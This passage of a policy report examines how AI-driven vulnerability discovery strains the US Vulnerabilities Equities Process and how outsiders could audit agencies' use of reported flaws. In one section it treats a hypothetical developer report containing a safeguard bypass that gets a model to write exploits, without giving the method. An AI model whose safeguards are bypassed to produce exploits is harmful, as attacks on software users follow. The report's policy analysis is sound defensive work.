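| 20% | Top of Herr and Schneier's range | 49% | 56% |
| 60% | Assumed | 94% | 95% |

The formula treats the yearly chances as constant and independent, but real rates change. A conference talk about one part of Windows can lead hundreds of people to look for flaws there, and a leaked exploit may show people where to find the next one. The formula also counts every other holder of the flaw, including a researcher who helps the public by reporting it.

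To reach a decision, a board has to add what the flaw is worth and what it could cost. Suppose that:

- *b* is the value of another year's access, over and above the agency's next-best way in
- *P* is the chance that someone else will have the flaw by the end of that year
- *q* is the chance that such a person attacks with it
- *h* is the harm in a year of such attacks that disclosure would have prevented.

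The agency should keep the flaw for another year only if *b* is greater than *P* × *q* × *h*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the access is worth $50 million a year, an attack would do $1 billion of preventable harm, and half of those who get the flaw would attack. The agency should then disclose once the chance that someone else has the flaw passes 10%. If the chance of someone else finding it is 5.7% a year and nothing leaks, the agency can keep the flaw for one year but not two, because the total chance reaches 11% by the end of the second. Adding a 5% chance of a leak raises the total above 10% in the first year, so the agency should disclose at once. If the yearly chance of someone else finding the flaw is 13% or 20%, the agency should disclose at once even if its security is perfect.

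Nobody can measure *b* or *h* this precisely, and a board shouldn't pretend to, but the exercise shows which facts matter. The case for secrecy gets weaker every year unless the agency has evidence that nobody else has found the flaw. This supports the charter's yearly review. An agency that wants to keep a flaw should also have to say what it would do without it, because the flaw's value is only its advantage over that alternative.

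### How AI changes the numbers

Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for 2026, so any claim that AI has raised *r* to a particular level is a guess. Recent evidence does suggest that AI is raising it. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers and partners found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks. Others can run similar searches. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Google (2026) told a US House hearing in June that it had caught a criminal who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

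If open models trail the leaders by six or seven months, anyone may be able to find a flaw within that time that only the best model can find today. At the assumed rate of 60% a year, others would find half of the flaws in a stockpile in about nine months, which is plausible for popular open-source code.

Some evidence suggests a smaller rise. In David's test, other models usually missed the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Large programs contain many flaws, so two searches can find different ones. Models will also search far less often for flaws in software that few people can obtain, such as the code in a foreign radar. A board should therefore assume a much higher *r* for a web browser than for an obscure military product.

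AI can also shorten an exploit's life by helping the software's maker fix flaws. When Mozilla fixed Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview's help, any agency that had been keeping one of them secret lost it, whether or not a rival had found it. But *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) puts the average time that organisations take to install a fix at 243 days, far longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw once the fix is out. Someone who favours secrecy could argue that disclosure therefore does more harm now. That argument is poor for products that update themselves but better for hospital equipment that nobody can patch quickly.

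Exploits are also becoming faster and less expensive to replace. The developers Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had already found into a working exploit. Healey describes Mythos Preview producing eight exploits from known flaws within a few hours, for well under $20,000. If an agency can replace a lost exploit overnight, keeping one is worth little more than the cost and delay of finding another, and even a small risk to the public outweighs that.

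However, attackers can also replace a fixed flaw easily. Ablon and Bogart noted that if another flaw usually exists, fixing one gives users only modest protection. The government then gains less by keeping a single flaw, and users gain less from its disclosure, so the board learns very little by considering flaws one at a time. Fixing a few hundred together can make a product much harder to break into, as Mozilla tried to do. So for heavily used software, it is more useful to decide whether to disclose everything the model found in that product.

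### The case for replacing the process

Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive use because AI will discover a large number of them. The subtitle of their September 2026 article calls for moving beyond the VEP altogether. Daniel's support is notable because he ran the VEP from the White House and defended it publicly after Heartbleed.

The workload alone gives them a strong case. In 2016 Healey estimated that the government's whole stock of zero-days numbered in the dozens. If agencies now submitted 2,000 flaws a year and the board spent half an hour on each, every monthly meeting would last more than 80 hours. The members would end up approving most of the submitting agencies' recommendations without reading them, and the NSA would probably write many of those recommendations.

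The yearly review schedule is also out of date. It made sense when an exploit could last for seven years, but if others learn within nine months of half the flaws a government keeps, they will already know about most of them by the first review.

A faster process could disclose by default and in bulk. Agencies would send makers every flaw they found in software that Americans commonly use, and the board would hear only requests for exceptions. Each exception would name the operation it was for and expire after perhaps three months. Makers already can't keep up with the reports they have, so agencies would have to rank the flaws and send proposed patches with them. Otherwise, many of the flaws would remain unfixed after disclosure.

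### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, then White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, argued for keeping some flaws secret when he published the charter. He wrote that they let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). Such opponents patch their computers and don't fall for crude tricks, so an undisclosed flaw may be an agency's only way in. The intelligence it gathers there can expose an attack on thousands of American companies.

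Disclosure by the United States wouldn't make its rivals disclose flaws, either. China's reporting rule gives its agencies a steady supply of them whatever the United States does. An agency that loses access halfway through an operation can also lose far more than the money it spent on the exploit. For instance, it may be following a group that is preparing to sabotage a power grid. Even if a model finds a new flaw overnight, the agency can't recover the weeks of messages it missed.

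These are good reasons to keep a flaw for a particular operation, or to keep one in a product that hardly anyone in the government's own country uses. They don't justify stockpiling browser and phone exploits in case one proves useful. Stockpiling was easier to justify when replacements took months to build, and governments have since shown that they can't always keep their stockpiles secure.

### Running a capability report through the procedure

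Suppose a company finds during development that its model can exploit software flaws by itself, as in an example from FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*. The company reports this to CISA, along with 40 unpatched flaws in real products, a way to bypass safeguards, and its elicitation method. It also offers CISA access to the model.

If the makers don't know about the 40 flaws, each one qualifies for the VEP. The NSA's secretariat would notify the other departments on the next business day, so a report the company sent to a civilian agency would reach the Pentagon, the CIA and the FBI almost at once. If an agency objected to disclosing a flaw, the maker might not learn of the flaw for about two months, even without an appeal. The company can avoid this process by reporting the flaws to the makers before it reports them to CISA.

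The bypass is harder to classify. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and excludes the misuse of a device's available features. A prompt that gets a model to write an exploit arguably harms neither the model nor its data. But an agency still faces the same choice as with an ordinary flaw, because the developer can usually fix the bypass if the agency reports it. The government should therefore amend the definition to include bypasses. The amendment would matter less in this example, where the developer already knows about the bypass, than in cases where an agency or an outside researcher finds it first.

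| Part of the report | Can the charter's procedure decide it? | What disclosure achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched flaws | Yes, unless the makers already know | A fix for every user |
| Safeguard bypass | Yes, with a wider definition | A fix on the developer's servers, a warning elsewhere |
| Elicitation method | No, because no product is at fault | Better testing by those who receive it |
| Finding that the model can hack | No | Time for defenders to prepare |
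| Use of the model | No | Nothing, since the model works as before |

A vote to disclose would therefore leave the NSA free to accept the offer of access and find 40 more flaws the next day. The government needs to decide separately whether an agency may use the model offensively, and the National Security Council is better placed to make that decision than a board that meets to discuss individual flaws.

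An equities procedure for AI could handle the whole report as follows:

1. The receiving office separates the report into its parts and forwards only what each recipient needs.
2. Flaws and bypasses that came from outside go to the makers within five days. No agency may ask to keep them, because the sender offered them for repair.
3. Before an agency uses the model offensively, its defenders run it on the software that hospitals, utilities and government offices depend on, and report what they find.
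4. The agency logs every later search. New flaws in widely used products go to their makers unless the board grants a short exception.
5. The National Security Council reviews permission to use the model every six months and whenever a much stronger version arrives.

The second step means intelligence agencies lose the use of reported flaws, some of which an operation might have needed. In return, companies can report flaws without supplying an exploit for a break-in. An agency that has the model can still use it to look for flaws itself.

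The third step would probably meet the most resistance. Searching the software behind a country's hospitals and utilities takes computing time and skilled people, and an agency in a crisis will say that it can't wait. The council could let the agency start the offensive and defensive searches together if it gives the defensive search a fixed share of the computing and sends out the results as they arrive. For a foreign weapon system that nobody at home uses, there would be no domestic software to search first, and the council's decision would be an ordinary one of foreign policy.

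## Checking from outside that reports are used for defence

A rule that an agency must tell a software maker about a reported flaw within five days works only if someone outside the agency can find out when it misses the deadline. In the United States, outsiders have very little information to check this with. The government has published only one annual count of disclosed flaws, without dates, and most of the bodies that might demand more information lack either the authority or the staff to do so.

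### What an overseer would need to see

To check how an agency handled a report, an overseer needs to know when it arrived, who opened it, whether an offensive unit used it, when the people who could fix the problem heard about it, and when the fix came out. The invented log below covers ten flaws in widely used software, with days counted from when the agency learned of each one.

| Flaw | Origin | Hackers opened the file | First offensive use | Maker heard | Patch came out |
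|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer's report | Never | None | Day 3 | Day 40 |
| B | Developer's report | Day 1 | Day 9 | Day 370 | Day 410 |
| C | Developer's report | Day 2 | Day 20 | Day 365 | Day 400 |
| D | Agency's own search | Day 0 | None | Day 5 | Day 35 |
| E | Agency's own search | Day 0 | None | Day 7 | Not yet |
| F | Agency's own search | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 730 | Day 760 |
| G | Agency's own search | Day 0 | Day 12 | Day 740 | Day 775 |
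| H | Agency's own search | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 1,100 | Day 1,160 |
| I | Agency's own search | Day 0 | Day 45 | Day 1,460 | Day 1,500 |
| J | Agency's own search | Day 0 | Day 10 | Never | None |

The agency can truthfully announce that it disclosed nine of the ten flaws, or 90%. But its hackers had started using six of those nine at least eleven months before the maker heard about them. The median wait for disclosure across the nine was 370 days. All three flaws reported by the developer count as disclosed, so the disclosure rate for outside reports would be 100%, even though the agency's hackers had exploited two of those flaws for almost a year. Flaw E also counts as disclosed, although users of the affected software still have no patch.

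Most of these entries are easy to collect, since the computer that stores the reports can record each time someone opens one. The first offensive use is harder to establish because hackers record it in their own files, so an auditor has to compare the log with the records of operations. To stop anyone from rewriting the log later, the agency could give the overseer a hash of it every month. The log should identify flaws by number only, because a list with technical details would be worth stealing.

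The log needs different dates for a report about a model's general ability, because no single patch protects against that ability. It would show when CISA warned hospitals and power companies, when software makers got access to the model, and when each hacking unit started using the model.

### The NSA's 91%

In 2015 the NSA said on its website that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. It said the rest were flaws that makers had already fixed or that it had withheld for national security reasons.

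Current and former officials told Reuters that November that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the software makers about them. A former White House official called it "a reasonable assumption" that much of the 91% consisted of flaws used this way. The figure could therefore include flaws that the agency used for a long time before disclosure, but these accounts don't show that long use was typical. Denelle Dixon-Thayer, then the legal chief at Mozilla, said the average gap between use and disclosure was unknown.

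A percentage also doesn't show how many flaws the agency kept, since 9% of 100 is nine and 9% of 2,000 is 180. Michael Daniel, who later ran the VEP from the White House, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing flaws from 2010 to 2013. It did so internally because the wider process wasn't working. The word "historically" therefore covers several years in which nobody outside the agency checked its decisions.

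An official told Reuters that the share of serious flaws disclosed did not jump after the White House took over. The NSA may have been judging fairly by itself, or the other agencies may have mostly accepted its recommendations.

### The yearly reports to Congress

Since December 2019, US law has required the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to report on the VEP every year. According to the text on FindLaw, the intelligence committees receive a classified report with the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review, disclosed, and excluded, by category. A public appendix gives the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have patches.

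ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is less than a page long. In fiscal 2023 agencies disclosed 39 flaws, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The appendix lists the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect that figure. Yet under the White House charter for the process, an agency that discloses a flaw is supposed to follow up with the maker, and to notify the NSA-run secretariat if the maker is slow. Either agencies aren't following up or nobody adds up the results.

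The appendix also omits how many flaws the board considered, how many it kept and how long it had held the ten older ones. If the board disclosed 90% of new submissions, the 29 new disclosures came from about 32 submissions, and it kept about three. At that pace, it would have needed more than three years to accumulate the ten older flaws it released in 2023. One year of data can't show whether the board was clearing a backlog or keeps more than a tenth of flaws at first, in which case officials' figure of 90% may include those it discloses later.

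Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert, told Zero Day that at each earlier review the board must have decided the risk hadn't grown enough to stop using those ten flaws. Nobody has explained what changed. If the board released some because criminals or foreign spies had found them, publishing how many would give outsiders rare official evidence of how often others find the same flaws.

The director is supposed to publish appendices going back to 2018. When Senator Ron Wyden released the 2023 appendix near the end of the Biden administration, it was the only one public, and no later one appears to have come out by early December 2026. A gap in the statute may excuse some of the missing appendices. The director can skip a report if the secretariat's own annual report has already given Congress the same information, and the duty to publish covers only appendices attached to the director's report.

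Neither the classified report nor the appendix has to include the timing of disclosure or any offensive use. The charter requires the secretariat to record only which agency submitted a flaw, what the board decided and when, and whether to review it again. An auditor with all those records still couldn't fill in the invented log, because nobody has to record when the agency found a flaw or first used it.

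The charter also exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are due for rapid disclosure. This exemption probably covers many submissions to Gold Eagle. If so, they need no vote on secrecy, but they also stay out of the yearly count, so even a complete set of VEP reports wouldn't show whether hackers had used those flaws.

### Who can look inside the agencies

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest powers. They can read classified files, summon officials and restrict an agency's budget, so they could demand the full log at any time. Zero Day asked the office of Wyden, who sits on the Senate committee, whether the classified reports were enough for proper oversight, and the office said no. An aide added that the public can't tell how many decisions are unanimous, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones, or how many cases end in an appeal.

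Committee members usually can't publish what they learn, so a company that reports a flaw has to trust them. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) described Congress as "missing in action" on AI testing. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

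Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can trace whether a report is passed to a hacking unit. The 2015 information-sharing act already requires the inspectors general of seven departments and offices to review every two years how the government used information shared under the act, including reported flaws, and whether those uses were appropriate.

The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing intelligence matters, although Congress must then be notified. Inspectors general also have less job security than they used to. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector general who expects to be dismissed over an awkward audit has a reason not to start one.

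The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can do very little to check that reports are used for defence. Its job is to protect privacy and civil liberties in counterterrorism work, and it needs three members for a quorum (EPIC, 2025). It has had one, Beth Williams, since the president removed its Democrats in early 2025. Without a quorum, the board can't open new projects, though its staff can continue approved ones, according to The Record. In April, staff published a report that largely praised a disputed surveillance power, and civil liberties groups questioned its findings (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026).

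Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling two months later. Their case became much harder in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The appeal was still open in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. The Supreme Court's ruling also threatens any new watchdog that Congress might create within the executive branch.

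The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress, and the president can't dismiss its head. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes Executive Order 14409 for giving the office no role, though the order leaves the office's existing powers in place. The office can sue most agencies for their records, but a limit that predates the order prevents it from suing for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. An audit of the NSA's use of reports would therefore need firm support from the intelligence committees.

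Courts have done more to make the government release documents than to monitor its conduct. A freedom-of-information lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, forced the government to release the earlier VEP rules in 2015, but no court reviews the board's decisions.

A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee publication either. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the administration had missed a deadline for declassifying a surveillance court's opinion almost two weeks earlier. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office also owes the VEP appendices, appeared to be withholding the opinion.

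### Britain's outside judge

Britain has the same conflict within GCHQ but a stronger outside check. GCHQ runs its equities process together with its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, and no statute sets out the procedure. Robert Hannigan, a former GCHQ director, said in 2017 that the government released more than 90% of the flaws it discovered, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation. Like the NSA's figure, his doesn't include how long GCHQ had used the flaws before releasing them.

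GCHQ published an outline of the process in 2018. Technical experts consider a flaw first, and then a board with members from other departments reviews it. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chairs a committee that oversees both groups. This gives defenders more influence than they have in Washington, where the NSA runs the secretariat, but everyone in charge still belongs to GCHQ.

The independent check is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects the process. Judges in the same office must also approve the warrants for much of the British government's hacking, so the office can compare the flaws GCHQ kept with the operations that may have used them. No American body outside the executive branch is known to make this comparison routinely. But Britain doesn't publish even a yearly count of flaws, so a foreign company that reports one there must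 rely on the commissioner.

### Secret tests of AI models

The June order's threshold for covered frontier models is classified. Hickok also objects that smaller developers, researchers and even many security staff at infrastructure companies won't know where it is or whether officials apply it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria or records. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress.

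She also writes that nobody can get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. This is probably right in practice, although the 2015 lawsuit shows that a determined group can sometimes get information about parts of a classified process.

There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy, as Hickok acknowledges. An adversary who read the benchmark could work out which exploits the government can and can't detect, and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. These risks justify hiding the test questions and detailed results, but not how many models the NSA has tested, which agencies ran them, or when defenders got access. The government could publish those facts after a six-month delay with very little risk.

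Outside testers could check the results without making them public. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien quote their colleague Theo Bearman, who notes that independent evaluators have no apparent role in the benchmarking and proposes rules that would give qualified evaluators access to models. He is mainly concerned that government testers can't keep up with the number of new models, but outsiders with security clearance could also notice if the NSA publicly rated a model harmless while its own hackers were relying on it.

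CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was reportedly told to stop publishing its assessments, which removed another check. (The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NSA (2026).) Outsiders could use the published assessments to see when the government knew what a model could do, and then ask how soon it had warned anyone. The Congressional Research Service points out that the centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency, so officials could easily end the practice. Developers can still publish their own tests, but those don't show when an agency read them.

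### What each reform would catch

| Reform | Failure it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Put the VEP into law | A president quietly dropping or reversing the rules | Flaws that agencies never submit |
| Move the secretariat out of the NSA | Slanted agendas and records | Flaws that the NSA never submits |
| Automatic disclosure after a deadline | Agencies keeping flaws for years | Use before the deadline |
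| Cleared outside auditors | False dates, unexplained access and early use | Activity that nobody recorded |
| Notice to the sender | Outside reports that reach hackers or sit in a queue | Flaws the agency found itself |
| Whistleblower routes | Use that a unit keeps out of the log | Anything that insiders consider normal |

Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson introduced the PATCH Act in May 2017, days after WannaCry. It would have written the review board into law and made the secretary of homeland security its chair, but Congress never passed it. In January 2018 the House passed a narrower bill that would have required the Department of Homeland Security to report on how it disclosed flaws, but the bill failed in the Senate. The 2019 reporting duty is still the only part of the process in statute.

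Jason Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could easily imagine the new administration changing the default from disclosure to secrecy. A statute that made disclosure the default would force a president to ask Congress before changing it. But agencies ignored their own rules from 2010 to 2013, and the director's office hasn't met its legal duty to publish, so a new law would need a penalty, such as freezing the money for buying exploits until the reports arrive.

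Moving the secretariat doesn't require Congress. The charter lets the White House official in charge of the process give the job to another agency if that agency's head agrees. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, recommended Homeland Security in 2016. CISA is the obvious office there, but it has since lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. It might struggle to challenge the NSA on technical points. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president and has no hackers of its own, may be a better choice for now.

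An automatic deadline would do much more to shorten secrecy than to prevent offensive use. In the invented log, a 90-day limit would have brought disclosure forward for seven flaws, including the one the agency never disclosed, but hackers had started using all seven by day 45. The limit should therefore be a few days for flaws reported by outsiders. For flaws an agency found itself, a rigid deadline could end an important operation at a critical moment, so a named official should be able to extend it in writing, with a copy to the intelligence committees.

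Outside auditors can find early use only if they can read the hacking unit's records as well as the report log. Who employs them also matters. The Brennan Center suggests Congress could create an independent authority to test AI models, but after the Supreme Court's ruling a president could probably fire its leaders. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office would be safer from dismissal. The executive branch could still refuse to open its files, so Congress would have to give the auditors a legal right to see them.

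Notifying the sender takes very little effort. The developer who reported flaw B would have learned on day 1 that hackers had opened the file, and could have called the software's maker that afternoon. If an agency objects that such a notice would expose its operations, the notice could name the agency but not the unit, or go to an employee of the developer who has a security clearance.

If a hacking unit copies a report without leaving a record, a colleague may be the only person who can expose it. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head or the Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine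 for about three weeks beyond that deadline, until a public dispute forced its release.

The legal definition of an urgent concern covers serious abuses and violations of law or executive order, so an agency's broken promise to a developer may not qualify. If a statute or an executive order banned offensive use of reported flaws, an employee who saw a colleague break the ban would have a much stronger claim to use this route.
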